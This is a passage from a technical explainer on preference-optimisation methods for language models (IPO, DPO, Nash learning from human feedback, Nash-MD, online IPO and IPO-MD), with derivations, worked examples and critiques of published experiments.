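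This can change which response ranks highest. Suppose responses a, b and c are equally likely under both μ and the reference policy. Raters prefer a to b 75% of the time, a to c 55% of the time, and b to c 95% of the time. The average win rates are 0.6 for a, 0.567 for b and 0.333 for c, so the IPO objective favours a.

Now suppose an engineer draws four responses at a time. A scoring model that ranks a above b above c picks the highest and the lowest, and raters label that pair. Among pairs of two different responses, 64% are now a against c, and the other two pairings make up 18% each. Under independent draws, each pairing would make up a third. Minimising the IPO loss on the selected pairs puts b above a by 0.035/τ, whereas the objective puts a above b by 0.033/τ. At τ = 0.1, b ends up 1.4 times as likely as a, when a should be 1.4 times as likely as b. This happens because a's narrowest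 win is over c, and the selection makes that comparison the most frequent.

Engineers often use the scoring model's ranking as the label instead of asking raters. The trained policy then keeps the scoring model's order, but the gaps between neighbouring responses change. In the same example, each gap is 0.28/τ, compared with 0.33/τ under independent draws.

How the pairs were chosen makes no difference when there are only two responses, because there is only one pair to weight. It also makes no difference when every preference probability equals one half plus the difference between the two responses' fixed scores, because one set of log-ratios then fits every pair exactly, however often each appears.

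*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives a version of the loss that works for pairs from any source. It draws a third response y'' from μ and compares both members of the pair with it. The target is then

[I(y, y'') − I(y', y'')] / τ.

The average of this target is exactly [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ for every pair, so nothing has to cancel across pairs. However, each pair requires a second judgement and an extra response. An existing dataset of single comparisons lacks these, so the target suits online training, where a judge is available throughout.

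### A unique minimum

Theorem 2 in the paper shows that if μ and πref have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to the same responses, then π⋆ is the only local or global minimum of L(π) among policies with that support. Training therefore can't get stuck at a different minimum within that set.

The proof gives each response its own adjustable number, called a logit, and obtains the policy by exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to one. The log-ratio gap is then a difference between two logits plus a constant, which makes the loss a quadratic function of the logits. Its curvature comes from the terms

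μ(y) μ(y') (logit(y) − logit(y'))²,

summed over all pairs. These terms are never negative, so the loss is shaped like a bowl. The only direction in which it stays flat is the one that raises all the logits by the same amount, and that leaves the policy unchanged.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, reached the same optimum by a shorter route that starts from the final loss. They assumed independent draws from a μ that gives every response positive probability, and set the derivative of the loss to zero for each response in turn. In terms of the log-ratio s, the resulting equations reduce to

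s(y) − E[s] = (p(y ≻ μ) − 1/2) / τ,

where the average E[s] is over μ. A response that wins exactly half of its comparisons therefore gets the average log-ratio, and every percentage point above that adds 0.01/τ. Their argument for uniqueness requires the comparisons to link all the responses, either directly or through a chain of other responses.

The theorem needs the support condition because the loss does not constrain responses that never appear in a pair. In an example in the original paper's appendix, the reference policy is uniform over three responses, but μ produces only two of them. Any policy with the right probability ratio between those two minimises the loss, whatever probability it gives the third. Every real dataset leaves out nearly all possible responses, so the theorem describes the idealised loss over all of μ rather than the loss an engineer computes from a dataset.

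The theorem also assumes a separate logit for every response. A language model computes its logits from shared weights through many nonlinear layers, so a loss that is convex in the logits can have many local minima in the weights. DPO's loss is also convex in the logits. IPO's advantage is that its loss always has a minimum at finite logits, while DPO's has none when one response wins every comparison.

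### Two responses with any preference

With only two responses, the methods are easy to compare exactly. Let q be the share of raters who prefer y to y'. The difference between the average win rates is q − 1/2, whatever the mix of the two responses in μ, so the optimal gaps are

- IPO: h = (q − 1/2)/τ
- DPO: h = log(q/(1 − q))/τ

The table gives the probability of y under each optimal policy when the reference policy assigns the two responses equal probability. The last column gives DPO's result with τ multiplied by four.

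| Share preferring y | τ | IPO | DPO | DPO with 4τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.574 | 0.800 | 0.586 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.953 | 0.999999 | 0.970 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.622 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through the unanimous case. IPO's policy approaches the 50:50 reference as τ grows and certainty as τ shrinks, so an engineer can set it anywhere in between by choosing τ.

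In the 80% rows, most of the difference between the methods at equal τ is one of scale. Near q = 1/2, the log-odds rise four times as fast as q, so DPO with 4τ behaves almost exactly like IPO with τ when raters are closely divided. The match is still good at 80%, but at 99% the gap is 0.49/τ for IPO and 1.15/τ for the rescaled DPO. With two responses, then, the choice between the losses matters mainly for preferences that are nearly unanimous, or that look unanimous because there are few labels.

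Limiting the gap in those cases is a drawback when the unanimity is real. At τ = 1, the optimal policy gives a 38% probability to a response that no rater would ever choose. Lowering τ reduces that probability, but it also widens the gap for every other pair, including those where the raters were divided.

### Experiments with three responses

The paper's experiments use a single prompt and a few possible responses, with no language model. The main tests use three responses, a, b and c, and the policy consists of three logits. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained it with Adam for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, on batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement from the dataset. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds, and the results hardly varied between seeds.

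The first dataset, D1, contains each pairing once: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. DPO converged to always choosing a at every τ tested. IPO's policy stayed spread over the three responses when τ was large and concentrated on a as τ fell.

IPO's answer for D1 can be worked out exactly. Let u be the gap between a and b, and v the gap between b and c. The gap between a and c must then be u + v, so the loss is

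(u − 1/(2τ))² + (v − 1/(2τ))² + (u + v − 1/(2τ))².

All three terms cannot be zero at once. If u and v both equal 1/(2τ), their sum is twice the target. The minimum is at u = v = 1/(3τ), which leaves the neighbouring pairs below the target and the outer pair, at 2/(3τ), above it. This agrees with the formula based on win rates, because a, b and c have average win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 against a uniform mix of the three. With a uniform reference policy, the resulting probabilities are:

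| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.321 | 0.230 |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0.034 | 0.001 |

Apart from relabelling, three such comparisons can turn out only one other way, as a cycle in which a beat b, b beat c, and c beat a. The paper mentions this dataset but does not pursue it. Both methods return the reference policy on it, as they do on the three-rater cycle, so it would not have shown a difference between them.

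D1 confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about language models. With batches of nine and only three comparisons, the policy trained on each comparison about 54,000 times. A language model usually trains on each one a few times at most, and it cannot adjust the probability of each response independently. The experiment therefore tests DPO under the conditions where it matters most that its loss has no minimum.

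### A dataset that does not match its result

The second test was meant to cover the opposite case, a response that never wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this more common in practice, since a response that appears only once has a good chance of losing. They report that DPO drove the probability of such a response to zero at every τ, while IPO kept it closer to the reference at large τ than at small τ.

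The dataset D3, as printed, cannot have produced this result. In one of its two comparisons a beat b, and in the other b beat a. Because c never appears, neither loss depends on its logit. The two comparisons cancel, so the reference policy is optimal for both methods. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues printed the same comparisons in their November 2023 revision and in the conference version. The accompanying text describes only the pair a and c as unobserved, which suggests that the real dataset included a comparison between b and c and that the printed one contains a mistake.

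The claim is correct for a dataset of that kind. Suppose c also lost once to b, while a and b still split their two comparisons. DPO's loss then keeps falling as c's probability shrinks, so its optimum gives c no probability at any τ. IPO's optimum puts c's log-probability, relative to the reference policy, 1/(2τ) below that of the other two. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, this gives c a probability of 0.233 and the others 0.384 each. The two losses therefore imply the result the paper describes, but the published details are not enough to reproduce the experiment.

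These minimal experiments prove that IPO's optimum still responds to τ when a response has won or lost every comparison. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that they are enough to prove IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. The paper left to future work the question of whether this sensitivity to τ produces better language models.

### What a common target costs

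Since every record has the same target, the IPO loss penalises a policy for separating a pair too much as well as too little. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a policy with a gap of 8 on some pair incurs the same loss as one with a gap of 2. For the policy with the gap of 8, the next training step lowers the winner's probability relative to the loser's, which is unhelpful if the loser is gibberish and deserves a large gap. *Margin Adaptive DPO* attributes IPO's regularisation to this same damping of easy pairs.

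As a result, further evidence for a response can lower its probability under IPO. With only the first two comparisons in D1, in which a beat b and b beat c, IPO can fit both exactly, with a gap of 1/(2τ) for each. At τ = 1, the probability of a is then 0.506. Adding the third comparison, in which a beat c, reduces it to 0.448. The gap between a and c was already 1/τ, twice the target, so the new comparison pulls the two responses together. Under DPO, another win for a over c always pushes them further apart.

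In this example, the answer from all three comparisons matches the average win rates. The two-comparison dataset leaves out a pairing that independent draws would have included, and its answer exaggerates a's lead. But real datasets rarely contain every pairing of the responses to a prompt, so how far IPO separates two responses can depend on which comparisons the dataset includes.

A different target for each pair would avoid some of these effects. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests setting each target according to how strongly the reference policy favours the wrong response, so that fitting the pair always puts the better response ahead. But this loss would no longer be a regression on average win rates, and its minimum would no longer be the optimum of IPO's objective. The trained policy would also move furthest from the reference on pairs where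 the reference most strongly favours the response labelled worse, which is where a single mistaken label would do the most harm.

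## December 2023: preferences as a two-player game

IPO scores each response by how often it beats responses from one fixed distribution, μ. If μ is a weak model, a response can score well by beating weak answers and still lose to good ones. In December 2023, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) aimed instead for a policy that no other policy beats on average. All seven IPO authors worked on the paper. Wang, Liu and Jin had studied a similar goal earlier that year, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes. Munos and colleagues added the KL penalty and an algorithm meant for language models.

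### A model that compares two responses

A reward model scores one response at a time. Munos and colleagues instead trained a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates p(y ≻ y'). They prompted a language model to pick the better of two summaries, converted one of its output logits into a number between 0 and 1, and trained the model to make that number match human choices. This procedure doesn't assume Bradley-Terry, so the preference model can represent cyclic preferences.

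A preference model also depends less on which distribution produced the responses in its training data. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its estimate for a pair is p itself, however the pair was chosen. For reward models, by contrast, Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards reproduce each response's average win rate against that distribution. A different distribution can therefore give different rewards, unless preferences really follow Bradley-Terry.

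Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate this with the three-rater cycle, in which most raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. The fitted rewards rank a first if the dataset omits comparisons between a and c, but b first if it omits comparisons between a and b.

The advantage shrinks when data is limited, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because the preference model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on.

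### The game and its equilibrium

For a given prompt, two players each choose a policy, π and π', and each policy generates a response. The first player's payoff is p(π ≻ π'), the probability that a rater prefers the first response, averaged over the responses the two policies can generate. The second player's payoff is 1 − p(π ≻ π'). Subtracting 1/2 from each payoff makes this preference game zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss.

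A best response to an opponent is a policy with the highest possible payoff against it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Since both players have the same options and mirrored payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which they use the same policy. A policy beats itself exactly half the time, and neither player can improve on that by switching, so no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that this idea already existed in social choice theory under the name "maximal lottery".

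In the three-rater cycle, any single response loses to one of the others two thirds of the time. A policy that picks each response with probability 1/3 wins half its comparisons against each of them, and this is the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues showed that, if no two responses tie, such mixing is necessary exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If there is one, always choosing it is the only equilibrium, even if the responses it beats form a cycle.

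Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects the diversity of human preferences better than reward maximisation does. In their example, three nearly equal groups of raters have conflicting preferences, and the equilibrium gives each of three responses a probability close to 1/3. Reward maximisation always picks one response, and a tiny shift in group sizes can change which one it picks.

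The example overstates the equilibrium's advantage because the sudden switch happens only without a KL penalty. If the group sizes differ by 1.5 percentage points, the highest and lowest of the three rewards differ by only about 0.02. At τ = 1 with a uniform reference policy, the two-stage method would then make the best-scoring response only 2% more likely than the worst-scoring one.

When the groups differ more in size, the equilibrium also does not play each group's first choice in proportion to its share of raters. Suppose 45% of raters rank the responses a, b, c, 30% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. By a formula from Pásztor and colleagues, the equilibrium plays a 50% of the time, b 10% and c 40%. It plays c more often than b even though more raters rank b first. If the first group grew beyond half of all raters, a would be a Condorcet winner and the equilibrium would never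 play b or c.

### The regularised fixed point

To keep the policy near responses that the preference model can judge, Munos and colleagues made both players pay for leaving the reference policy. The first player now maximises, and the second minimises,

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ πref) + τ KL(π' ‖ πref).

If the opponent π' is held fixed, the last term is a constant. What remains is the IPO objective with π' in the role of μ, so the best response has the familiar form

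π(y) = πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ) / Z.

At the equilibrium each player's policy is a best response to itself, so π' = π. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, put the two solutions in the same notation:

- offline IPO: π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ)
- regularised Nash equilibrium: π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ)

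The Nash formula differs from the IPO formula only in replacing the fixed opponent μ with the policy π itself. The right side of the IPO formula is known once the win rates are known, but the Nash formula has π on both sides, so one has to search for a policy that gives the same policy back when substituted into the right side.

The game's solution shares much of IPO's behaviour, including the limit of exp(1/τ) on how far the odds between two responses can shift. The two solutions are identical when there are only two possible responses, because IPO's optimum then does not depend on μ, but they can differ when there are three or more.

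The regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. Munos and colleagues take its existence from a standard minimax theorem. Uniqueness follows quickly from the fixed-point condition. Suppose two policies π and ρ both satisfy it. Take the logarithm of each condition, subtract one from the other, multiply by π(y) − ρ(y) and sum over responses. The normalising constants drop out, which leaves

τ [KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)] = p(π ≻ π) − p(π ≻ ρ) − p(ρ ≻ π) + p(ρ ≻ ρ) = ½ − 1 + ½ = 0.

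Both divergences must then be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy. The argument fails at τ = 0, where several equilibria can exist. For instance, if raters are indifferent between two responses that beat everything else, any mixture of the two is an equilibrium.

The table gives the regularised equilibrium for the groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, with a uniform reference policy.

| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
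| 1 | 0.351 | 0.336 | 0.312 |
| 0.1 | 0.508 | 0.241 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.107 | 0.368 |
| no penalty | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.400 |

Economists call this kind of solution a quantal response equilibrium. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) use that name in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* and show how the IPO loss relates to it. For a given opponent μ, the gradient of a general form of the loss measures how far the policy is from its best response to μ. Training with a fixed μ therefore leads to a best response to μ. Reaching the equilibrium requires an opponent that changes with the policy, which online IPO later provided.

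### Nash-MD step by step

The obvious way to find the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy repeatedly improves against a frozen copy of itself. When preferences are cyclic, the policy can cycle too, because leaning towards a makes c attractive, leaning towards c makes b attractive, and leaning towards b makes a attractive again. For many such methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of space.

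Nash-MD, the algorithm from Munos and colleagues, moves the opponent part of the way back to the reference policy. MD stands for mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that here uses KL divergence to measure how far each update moves the policy, so updates multiply probabilities instead of adding to them. With step size η, one round has two steps.

1. Form the opponent, a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) πref(y)^(ητ).
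2. Choose the new policy that maximises η p(π ≻ m) − KL(π ‖ m). The solution is π_new(y) ∝ m(y) exp(η p(y ≻ m)).

Their Theorem 1 bounds the distance from the policy to the regularised equilibrium π⋆ after each round:

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π⋆ ‖ π) + 2η².

The first term shrinks because mixing in the reference policy brings the opponent closer to the equilibrium, and because π⋆ does at least as well as any opponent in the regularised game. The second term comes from taking finite steps. With a constant η, the bound stops improving at 2η/τ because a policy that the update leaves unchanged is then a best response to the mixture m rather than to itself.

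The step size therefore has to shrink. With η = 2/(τ(t + 2)) in round t, counting from zero, the theorem gives

KL(π⋆ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1)).

The guarantee applies to the last iterate, the policy that training ends with, so there is no need to store or average earlier policies. Under this schedule, the mixture's weight on the reference policy is 2/(t + 2), which falls from 1 in the first round (t = 0) to 0.02 at t = 98. In the first round, the opponent is the reference policy and η = 1/τ, so if training starts from the reference policy, the first update gives exactly IPO's optimum for μ = πref. Later rounds correct it as the opponent changes.

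The convergence rate does not depend on the number of possible responses or on the probability of the rarest one. Munos and colleagues contrast this with Shani and colleagues' proof that plain self-play of this kind also converges in the regularised game, but at a rate that depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy. For whole responses, that probability is so small that the guarantee has little practical use.

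Nash-MD's own bound is weak when τ is small. The bound falls to 0.1 after 79 rounds at τ = 1, but takes about 1.25 million rounds at τ = 0.008, the value used in the paper's language experiments. The theorem also assumes that win rates are known exactly and that the policy has a separate probability for every response.

### The version for language models

For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact update with a policy gradient and called the result Nash-MD-PG. Each step draws a response y from the current policy and a response y' from the mixture, then asks the preference model for p(y ≻ y'). It then moves the log-probability of y in proportion to

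p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/πref(y)).

Subtracting 1/2 reduces the gradient's noise without changing its average. The gradient directly updates only the probability of y, whereas IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair.

Sampling from the mixture exactly would require summing over all possible responses. The program instead averages the two models' logits at each token, with weight β on the reference policy and 1 − β on the current one, and samples the next token from the result. This gives a somewhat different distribution over whole responses, and the paper does not analyse the difference.

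The mixing weight β is also a constant, which the engineer tunes separately from τ. At β = 0 the method is self-play. At β = 1 the opponent is always the reference policy, so the method uses reinforcement learning to optimise IPO's objective with μ = πref. For any β in between, the gradient is zero at a policy that is a best response to its own mixture with the reference. So in general, training settles at the regularised equilibrium only when β = 0. Munos and colleagues suggest reducing β to zero over time, which would bring the method closer to the theorem, but they did not test this.

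### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. All policies were T5X-L models that started from the same supervised model and were trained for 10,000 steps. The preference model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 92,820 comparisons. Its predictions matched human choices on about 78% of a test set, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size. Munos and colleagues used that reward model to train an RLHF baseline.

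The judge was a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, which compared 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies. The margin of error was at most 2.3 percentage points. The table gives the win rates of the Nash-MD-PG policies.

| β | Against the supervised model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 98.3% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
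| 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

Zeng and colleagues cite the 59.8% as evidence for the Nash approach, but the evidence is weak. That figure is the best of several settings. The result drops to 51.9% at β = 0.25 and then rises to 56.1%, a swing larger than the judge's sampling error, so differences between training runs probably matter as well. The Nash policies also learned from a slightly more accurate model of human preferences. Munos and colleagues say they meant the experiment to show how to implement the approach, not that it beats RLHF.

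The paper suggests that the β = 1 policy did poorly because it overfitted the preference model on responses from the supervised model, its fixed opponent. But an overfitted policy should still score well on its own training objective. According to the preference model used in training, with the KL penalty included, the β = 1 policy scored 93.3% against the supervised model, while the policies with smaller β scored between 96.7% and 98.6%. An exact best response to the supervised model would have had the highest score. The optimiser therefore stopped well short of its target, perhaps because a policy that already wins nearly every comparison gets little signal about how to improve. The experiment shows that a moving opponent helped this training procedure, but not that the equilibrium is a better target than IPO's optimum.

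Pásztor and colleagues later ran Nash-MD-PG on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, with prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset. Nash-MD-PG beat RLOO, an RLHF method, in 60.7% of comparisons. This is close to the 2023 figure, though here the judge was the preference model itself. Their best β was 0.75, one of the worst settings in the original experiment, so neither study gives a general rule for choosing β.

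### Objections to the equilibrium

Unlike offline IPO, finding the equilibrium requires training a preference model or keeping raters available, and the policy has to generate new responses throughout training. RLHF has similar requirements, but its second stage maximises a fixed objective, while here the opponent changes during training. Zeng and colleagues consider this harder optimisation problem the method's main drawback.

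Any error in the preference model also affects the policy. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call this problem "fragile consensus": an equilibrium can depend on margins too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose the model estimates that 52% of raters prefer y to y', but the true figure is 48%. At τ = 0.008 with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium makes y about 12 times as likely as y', when y' should be about 12 times as likely as y. A larger τ would make the mistake nearly harmless, but it would also weaken the policy's response to well-established preferences.

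Ahmed and colleagues also let the opponent choose the preference probabilities, within a set distance of the estimates, and look for the policy with the best worst-case result. Finding that policy exactly is computationally hard in general, so they solve an approximation. On small games, their policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD's on every prompt, and outside language models used as judges preferred its summaries in five of six configurations. The method protects only against errors within the distance the engineer allows. A large systematic bias in the preference model, such as a bias toward long answers, could exceed that distance.

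Averaging across raters would remain a separate problem even with a perfect preference model. Horwitz and colleagues point out that a response some raters love and others hate can have the same win rate as one that nearly everybody finds acceptable. Both the game and IPO treat these two responses as equal.

Finally, the equilibrium may randomise, so the same question can get different answers. Pásztor and colleagues consider this undesirable where consistency matters. This objection is weaker for regularised policies, because every KL-penalised optimum in this family, including those of RLHF and IPO, gives positive probability to every response the reference policy could produce. But as τ falls, the RLHF and IPO optima concentrate on one response unless there is a tie, while the Nash policy stays mixed when preferences form a cycle.

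### Letting one player move first

Pásztor and colleagues proposed an alternative in December 2025, based on Stackelberg games. A Leader writes a response, and a Follower reads it and tries to write one that raters will prefer. The Leader trains to do as well as possible against that reply. Because the Follower sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by being unpredictable, so without regularisation there is always a solution in which neither player randomises.

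With the groups of 45%, 30% and 25%, the Follower responds to a with c, to b with a, and to c with b. The Leader then wins 45% of the time with a, 30% with b and 25% with c, so it always plays a. The drawback is that raters prefer c to a 55% of the time, whereas nothing beats the Nash mixture more than half the time.

The Follower is also useful after training, because it can offer a second attempt. If the three groups are equally large, two draws from the Nash policy include a user's favourite response 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the Leader responds first and the Follower gives the later responses, the favourite is among the first two responses 67% of the time and always among the first three.

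In the experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Leader tied with Nash-MD-PG, winning 50.3% of comparisons, while the Follower, which had the advantage of reading a first draft, won 59.4%. When the Nash-MD-PG model was asked to improve its own answers, the preference model favoured the new version only 49.3% of the time, so training for revision does seem to matter. In a larger experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, the Leader followed 71.7% of the checkable instructions in IFEval and the Follower only 61.9%. The starting model showed a similar drop before any of this training, from 67.5% to 59.9%, possibly because the Follower's prompt is longer. The sequential game can avoid randomisation, but it relies on the same kind of preference model as the Nash game and is still affected by that model's errors.

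## March 2024: IPO on fresh samples is self-play

In March 2024, Calandriello and colleagues showed that if the model writes the compared responses itself, IPO trains it to play the preference game, as Nash-MD does. They kept the loss and changed only where the data come from. The two methods look different because IPO was designed to fit a regression to a fixed set of comparisons, while Nash-MD uses reinforcement learning against an opponent that changes during training.

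### The change to the loss

Offline IPO draws its pairs from a fixed distribution μ. Online IPO draws both responses from the current policy π, has a preference model compare them, and applies the usual loss to the winner yw and the loser yl:

(h(yw, yl) − 1/(2τ))².

Each update changes the policy, so the next batch comes from a slightly different distribution.

The connection to a Nash equilibrium was new, but others had already trained on fresh samples in this way. In February 2024, Guo and colleagues described Online AI Feedback, in which a language model judges pairs of responses from the model being trained. Winata and colleagues report that the method can use either the DPO loss or the IPO loss.

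A change in the policy affects the average loss by changing the log-ratio gap on each sampled pair and by changing which pairs are sampled. Online IPO's gradient includes only the first effect and treats the sampled responses as fixed data (a stop-gradient).

Leaving the sampling out of the gradient affects the result. Suppose raters all prefer the first of two responses, the reference policy is uniform and τ = 0.1. IPO's target gap is then 5, which gives the first response a probability of 99.3%. If the gradient also covered the sampling, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1.4, where that probability is only 80%. This is because two identical responses always have a gap of zero and so a loss of 25. A policy could therefore reduce its average loss by producing different responses more often, regardless of what raters prefer.

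### The expected gradient

As before, let s(y) = log(π(y)/πref(y)). Apart from a constant, the IPO loss is twice the variance of s(y) − p(y ≻ μ)/τ over responses from μ. Now let μ be a frozen copy of π. Only s(y) depends on the parameters in training, and its gradient is ∇ log π(y). The gradient of twice a variance is four times a covariance, so

∇L = 4 Cov( s(y) − p(y ≻ π)/τ, ∇ log π(y) ).

A covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The average of ∇ log π(y) over responses from π is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. That removes the second part and leaves

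∇L = −(4/τ) E[ (p(y ≻ π) − τ s(y)) ∇ log π(y) ].

In self-play, a player improves π against a frozen copy of itself, π', by climbing the gradient of p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ πref). The first term contributes E[p(y ≻ π) ∇ log π(y)]. The derivative of the KL term is E[(s(y) + 1) ∇ log π(y)], and the 1 again averages to zero. The self-play direction is therefore

E[ (p(y ≻ π) − τ s(y)) ∇ log π(y) ].

This is the same expectation, so gradient descent on the online IPO loss moves the policy, on average, in the self-play direction, with the step scaled by 4/τ.

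Calandriello and colleagues give the multiple as 2/τ. In their proof, they count only the cases where the first response wins, which is half of the loss they define. The factor changes the length of the step but not its direction. Their code uses a simplified loss that amounts to the original multiplied by τ, so the multiple no longer depends on τ.

### Where the gradient vanishes

Suppose the policy has a separate logit for every response. The gradient for the logit of y is then

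4π(y) [ s(y) − p(y ≻ π)/τ − average ],

where the average of the first two terms runs over responses from π. If every response has positive probability, all these gradients are zero only when s(y) − p(y ≻ π)/τ is the same for every response, or

π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π)/τ).

This is the fixed-point condition for the regularised Nash equilibrium, and only one policy satisfies it.

Proposition 4.1 in the paper calls this equilibrium "the minimiser of the online IPO objective", which is correct only if the data is held fixed. If we sample pairs from the equilibrium policy and keep them fixed, that policy has the lowest possible loss on them. Chen and colleagues proved that the IPO loss has a unique optimum for any fixed sampling distribution that covers every response, so no other policy achieves the same loss. When the data changes with the policy, the lowest loss may occur elsewhere, as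 it did at the gap of 1.4.

The proposition also doesn't prove that training reaches the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that self-play by policy gradient can converge, but its guarantee may require strong regularisation.

The gradients of online IPO and self-play match for any network, however it shares parameters between responses. The equilibrium result is less certain for language models because it assumes a policy that can represent any distribution. A network that cannot adjust each response's probability separately may reach a zero gradient at a policy other than the equilibrium, and self-play would stop there too.

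### What the equivalence depends on

Both responses must be independent draws from the current policy. The derivation replaces a difference between average win rates with a single label, which works because the pair and the opponent come from the same distribution. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step in a related algorithm.

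Engineers often sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, or reuse responses from earlier in training. The two responses may still be independent, but they no longer come from π. Training then optimizes for a best response to the distribution they came from. Keeping only the best and worst of several samples causes a bigger problem, as it does offline, because the two responses are no longer independent.

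The preference model must also satisfy p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1. A language model that compares two texts may violate this by giving a higher score to whichever comes first. Over many pairs, online IPO is trained on each combination in both orders, and its gradient depends on half the difference between the two scores, so a fixed bonus for coming first cancels. The usual self-play update scores y only in the first position. A fixed bonus still averages out, but a bonus that depends on the responses does not, so the two methods follow different gradients. Querying the preference model in both orders and averaging would restore the equivalence.

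Finally, the match is between expected gradients. On any single pair the two methods make different updates.

### Updating both responses

Let f = p(y ≻ y') − 1/2 − τh(y, y') for a sampled pair. A one-sided update, in the style of Nash-MD-PG, changes the log-probability of y only:

f ∇ log π(y).

Online IPO's update is contrastive, meaning that it raises one response and lowers the other. Scaled to have the same average, it is

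½ f (∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y')).

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of f, so the contrastive update is the average of the one-sided updates for (y, y') and (y', y).

In the student's email example, suppose the policy still equals the reference and gives the apology with probability 0.9 and the rude answer with probability 0.1. As before, 80% of raters prefer the apology. Let the log-odds of the apology be the only parameter. The one-sided update is 0.27 if the rude answer comes first and 0.03 if the apology does, although the comparison is the same. The contrastive update is 0.15 in either order. Both methods have an average update of 0.027, but the variance is 0.0059 for the one-sided update and 0.0033 for the contrastive one.

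Calandriello and colleagues give a condition under which the contrastive estimate has lower variance than the one-sided estimate. The condition is stricter than necessary, and the email example doesn't meet it. The contrastive estimate averages the one-sided updates for the two orders, which have the same variance, so its variance is never higher than theirs. When the condition holds, averaging reduces the variance by at least half.

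Nash-MD-PG uses a slightly different one-sided update, which leaves out the log-ratio of y'. All log-ratios are zero at the start of training, so the comparison applies exactly there. Later, the extra term could add noise to the contrastive update, so the guarantee doesn't cover the whole run. The contrastive update also takes more compute, because it backpropagates through two responses per pair.

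### IPO-MD

Nash-MD pulls the opponent part of the way back to the reference policy. Calandriello and colleagues applied the same idea to online IPO and called the result IPO-MD. It draws both responses from the geometric mixture

m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−β) πref(y)^β

and keeps the loss unchanged. At β = 0 this is online IPO, and at β = 1 it is IPO with μ = πref. Mixing with μ instead of πref would interpolate between online IPO and offline IPO on the original data, but engineers often have no access to the model that wrote those data.

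To compare IPO-MD with Nash-MD-PG, let

a(y) = p(y ≻ m) − τ s(y).

With a separate logit for each response, the two methods change the logit of y in proportion to

- IPO-MD: m(y) [a(y) − average of a under m]
- Nash-MD-PG: π(y) [a(y) − average of a under π]

Both changes are zero for every response exactly when a(y) is constant, which means that

π(y) ∝ πref(y) exp(p(y ≻ m)/τ).

So the two methods have the same fixed point, a policy that is a best response to its own mixture with the reference policy. For β above zero they approach it along different paths, because IPO-MD weights each response by its probability under the mixture. Suppose the policy gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gives it 0.2. At β = 0.125, its probability in the mixture is at least 0.0019. IPO-MD therefore samples it about twice as often as it would from the policy alone, and has a better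 chance of correcting the policy if the response is good and its probability has fallen too low.

The paper's formula for the IPO-MD gradient does not subtract the average. The proof treats the average of ∇ log π(y) as zero under the mixture, but it is zero only under π. Without the subtraction, the gradient would generally not be zero at the fixed point, so the correction supports the paper's conclusion that the fixed points coincide.

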